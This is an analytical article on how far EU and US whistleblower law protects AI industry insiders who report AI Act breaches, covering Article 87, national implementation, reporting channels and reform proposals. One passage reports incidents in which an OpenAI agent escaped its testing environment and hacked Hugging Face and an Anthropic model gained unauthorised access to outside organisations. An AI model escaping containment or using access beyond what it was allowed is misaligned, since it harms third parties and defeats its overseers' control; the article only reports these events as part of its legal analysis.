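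The second premise is reasonable, at least for AI systems. Much of the AI Act's method comes from product law: providers place systems on the market, independent bodies check some of them beforehand, and authorities can order a recall. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also gives the AI Office the powers that market surveillance authorities have over ordinary products.

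The first premise is the weak one because it leaves out a condition. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers breaches of a product safety law only if that law is among "the Union acts set out in the Annex". The Annex includes the general product safety directive, the rules on approving motor vehicles, and a few acts on weapons, explosives and defence products. It also includes the laws on manufactured products listed in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs market surveillance.

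The annex to the Whistleblower Directive does not name the AI Act, so the Directive could only have covered the Act through the market surveillance regulation. But the AI Act did not add itself to that regulation's list. Its full title names the nine laws it amended, and neither the market surveillance regulation nor the Directive is among them. Lawmakers could have amended the Directive to include the AI Act, as they did for six other laws between 2020 and 2024, including those on crypto-assets and corporate due diligence.

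Article 87 is also hard to explain if AIWI was right, because it would have made the Directive apply from August 2026 to reports that the Directive already covered. AIWI could reply that lawmakers sometimes restate a rule for clarity, but the wording of the annex still counts against its reading.

The Commission took a narrower view. Its statement in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) said that protection for reports of AI Act infringements would start only on 2 August 2026, although other laws within the Directive's scope might already cover some AI-related activities. On this view, an insider who reported before then would be protected only if the report concerned a breach of one of those other laws. For example, someone who reported that a faulty AI component made a medical device dangerous could rely on medical device law. AIWI also made this more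 modest argument, which is sound.

AIWI's argument is also harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the annex refers to "manufactured products" and a model is essentially a very large file of numbers that developers build into other software. The AI Act regulates models in a separate chapter from AI systems, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office its market surveillance powers over systems, not models. A court that accepted AIWI's argument for a recruitment tool might still reject it for the model the tool is built on. The argument is therefore weakest for staff at the leading AI developers, whom AIWI mainly serves.

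Under the reasonable-grounds test, an insider who relied on AIWI's reading in good faith could still have had protection in court, even if the reading was wrong. But the employer's lawyers would have pointed to the Commission's statement, and to AIWI's own advice, on the same page as its reading, that insiders would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU before August.

Article 87 has no transitional rule for people who reported before August and suffered retaliation afterwards. Their safest course was probably to send the report again after 2 August, since the Directive also covers past breaches.

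### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Omnibus did not change the date for whistleblower protection, but it postponed many of the duties whose breach an insider might report. The high-risk requirements now start in December 2027 for areas such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, these requirements apply only once the provider significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An engineer working on an older recruitment tool may therefore have no breach of the high-risk rules to report even in 2028.

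The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which might protect someone who warns in November 2027 that a product will miss the December deadline. This wording is much harder to apply to a warning in 2026 about a duty that starts more than a year later.

The delay matters less to staff at the leading AI developers, because the duties for general-purpose models already apply. The Act's bans on certain practices also apply already, and since 2 December 2026 they have covered AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

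Article 87 applies directly in every member state, but the Directive it refers to takes effect through national law. If a national whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers, that country's parliament may have to add the AI Act. Koivula and Koch warned in 2025 that some countries might be late. They also noted that the Commission had not yet confirmed that all existing national laws met the Directive's standards.

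Germany published its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), on 28 July 2026, five days before Article 87 took effect. The government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), had reached parliament in March. An early draft amended the German whistleblower act specifically to implement Article 87. If the final law kept that amendment, German courts have a national rule to apply.

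An insider in a country that has not updated its law can argue that Article 87 applies anyway and that judges should interpret national law to fit it. The employer can reply that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Courts will have to decide whether Article 87's reference to the directive changes that, and few engineers will want to be the first to go to court over it.

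### National authority or AI Office

Where retaliation is concerned, Article 6(4) of the Directive gives insiders no reason to choose a national authority over the AI Office, although Koivula and Koch advise them to do so.

Their advice makes more sense for what happens after the report. The Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, so the AI Office is not bound by the Directive's rules on following up reports, telling the whistleblower the outcome and keeping their identity secret. It has made its own promises instead. The AI Office also has no duty to help whistleblowers in retaliation cases, whereas member states must ensure that national authorities do. In some countries, this help can include certifying that a person qualifies for protection.

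The difference could matter most to someone who later wants to go to the press. Article 15 protects people who go public if an external report did not lead to appropriate action in time, and the Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a competent authority. Someone who told only the AI Office and then waited for months could argue that Article 6(4) puts them in the same position, but this is not clear from the text. The chairs of the Code of Practice had asked for equal rights on this point.

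On the other hand, a national authority would have to pass a report about a general-purpose model to Brussels, so more people would handle the report. The authority also might not accept anonymous reports.

Staff at a model provider therefore keep their protection against retaliation if they report directly to the AI Office. Anyone who might want to go public later would be safer reporting to a national authority as well.

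### Insiders and helpers whom the Directive does not cover

Most people who work on frontier AI are outside the EU. Of the roughly 15,000 in the United States, AIWI estimates that about 5,000 work in research and engineering. It says none of the 15,000 has legal clarity about when whistleblower protection applies to serious AI risks. They can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI believes the EU protects them against retaliation only if their contracts fall under EU law.

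Koivula and Koch think that the Directive covers someone based in the EU on a foreign contract and someone abroad on an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the Directive does not mention contracts in this way. Article 4 refers to workers, the self-employed and other groups. Cross-border cases could still depend on which court hears them and which country's law it applies.

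For Americans, AIWI suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) whistleblower programme. Insiders may qualify for protection if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. This requires a separate procedure, but reporting to the AI Office does not automatically rule it out.

The SEC route covers only some safety problems. If a company told investors that its models were secure when it knew they were not, an engineer with proof may have a case. The engineer probably has no case if the company told investors nothing about security.

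AIWI also argues that people will report to a foreign regulator without local protection, citing the 20% of SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 that went to people outside the United States. But AIWI acknowledges that the AI Office, unlike the SEC, does not pay rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many Americans will report to the AI Office.

California law has since become clearer for some of these workers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the state's AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of certain safety incidents. Many of the 15,000 do not have these responsibilities. Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules.

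People who help a whistleblower can also face lawsuits, for example over trade secrets. The Directive protects "facilitators", but AIWI doesn't qualify because it is an organisation. The Directive also protects legal entities connected with the whistleblower through work, but that seems to fit a consultant's own firm better than a charity the consultant asked for advice.

AIWI's individual advisers are not clearly protected either. The Directive covers facilitators only if they help "in a work-related context", which it defines in terms of the work through which someone learns of a breach. Third Opinion reduces this risk by asking insiders not to share confidential information.

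The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called in 2018 for the Directive to protect legal persons, according to its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*. In early 2026 the Committee consulted 84 organisations as part of the Commission's current review of the Directive.

### Models that a company uses only internally

A developer can use a new model for its own research or programming long before selling it. In 2025, Koivula and Koch thought it was unclear whether reports about risks from such internal use would qualify for protection, and it is still unclear.

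The uncertainty comes from the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development in Article 2(8). Recital 97 adds that a provider's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use, which suggests that lawmakers also had unreleased models in mind.

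Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical question. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information.

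Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

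A request for information does not establish that the Act applies. If the Commission later finds a breach, insiders will know that at least some events during testing are reportable. If it accepts that the research exemption covers such events, someone who witnesses another escape may have to find a different law that the company broke.

In the meantime, the inquiries probably help whistleblowers a little, because reasonable grounds for a report are easier to show when the regulator is itself asking companies about similar events.

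### One engineer's report in different circumstances

Weak cybersecurity at a model provider, the example used earlier, breaches Article 55. If an engineer reports it to the AI Office and the employer finds out, whether the law protects the engineer depends on the date, the contract and whether the company has released the model.

| Contract and model | Report in March 2026 | Report in September 2026 |
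|---|---|---|
| German contract, released model | Protected only if the problem also breaches another law that the Directive covers | Protected, with reasonable grounds |
| German contract, model used only internally | Protected only if the problem also breaches another law that the Directive covers | Uncertain |
| Californian contract, either model | No EU protection, possibly some under US law | No EU protection, possibly some under US law |

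In March, the German engineer's protection depends on what an attacker could steal. If the weakness exposes users' conversations, it may breach data protection law, which the Directive already covers. If it exposes only the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, Article 55 may be the only rule it breaches. The engineer would then have to persuade a court that AIWI's product safety argument is right.

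By September, the Directive fully protects someone who reports on a released model, including by reversing the burden of proof, assuming Germany has updated its law.

If the company uses the model only internally, the engineer's protection depends on the unresolved question of whether the AI Act covers such models. The engineer may be able to avoid that question if the company keeps the unreleased model on the same servers as one it already sells, because the weakness then affects the released model too, and the engineer can report that.

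The August date changes nothing for the Californian engineer. SB 53 may protect the engineer if their job includes managing the relevant risks and theft of the model could lead to a catastrophe. But it covers reports made within the company or to American authorities, so an engineer who reports only to EU authorities cannot rely on it.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, fits this case much better. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it would protect people who report security failures that could let others acquire emerging AI technology. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and AIWI was still preparing proposed amendments in July 2026.

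### Dangers that break no law

Like the Directive, many American whistleblower laws protect people only when they report a breach of the law. The July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch treats this as a basic flaw for AI, because the risks are new and legislation has not caught up with them.

They would ideally protect any report of a danger to public health and safety, as New York's law does. Failing that, they would use a threshold like SB 53's and protect reports of a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Unlike SB 53, they would not limit how the harm could come about.

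The AI Act narrows this gap in the EU. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a researcher who thinks the company has overlooked a danger can often report an inadequate risk assessment. The gap remains when a model is dangerous even though the company has complied with the law, or when the model is not powerful enough for the systemic-risk rules to apply. Member states may extend their own laws to such cases, but the Directive does not require them to.

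The objection to the broader rule is that people disagree about which models are dangerous, so an employer could face claims over warnings that most experts would reject. To address this, Ganz and Koch propose protecting only beliefs that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. That standard could still cover a wide range of warnings, because experts disagree so much about AI.

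The guide's recommendations would also fill some of the other gaps. They would protect "persons" rather than "individuals", which could include organisations that help whistleblowers, and they cover outside firms that test models. They would explicitly protect researchers who raise risks as part of their job, and count lost shares and stock options as damage. Shares and similar awards make up roughly half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite.

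In other respects, the Directive already protects whistleblowers more than Ganz and Koch's proposal would. They would require whistleblowers to show that their report contributed to the retaliation, although they would presume this for any punishment within 90 days. The Directive requires employees to show only that they made a report and suffered harm, and it sets no 90-day limit.

The two published versions of the guide differ on whether the law should protect public disclosure. The PDF does not recommend this, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. In the web version, Ganz and Koch write that an excellent law would protect public disclosure, at least when there is an imminent and material danger to public health and safety. The Directive has required EU member states to protect such disclosures since December 2021.
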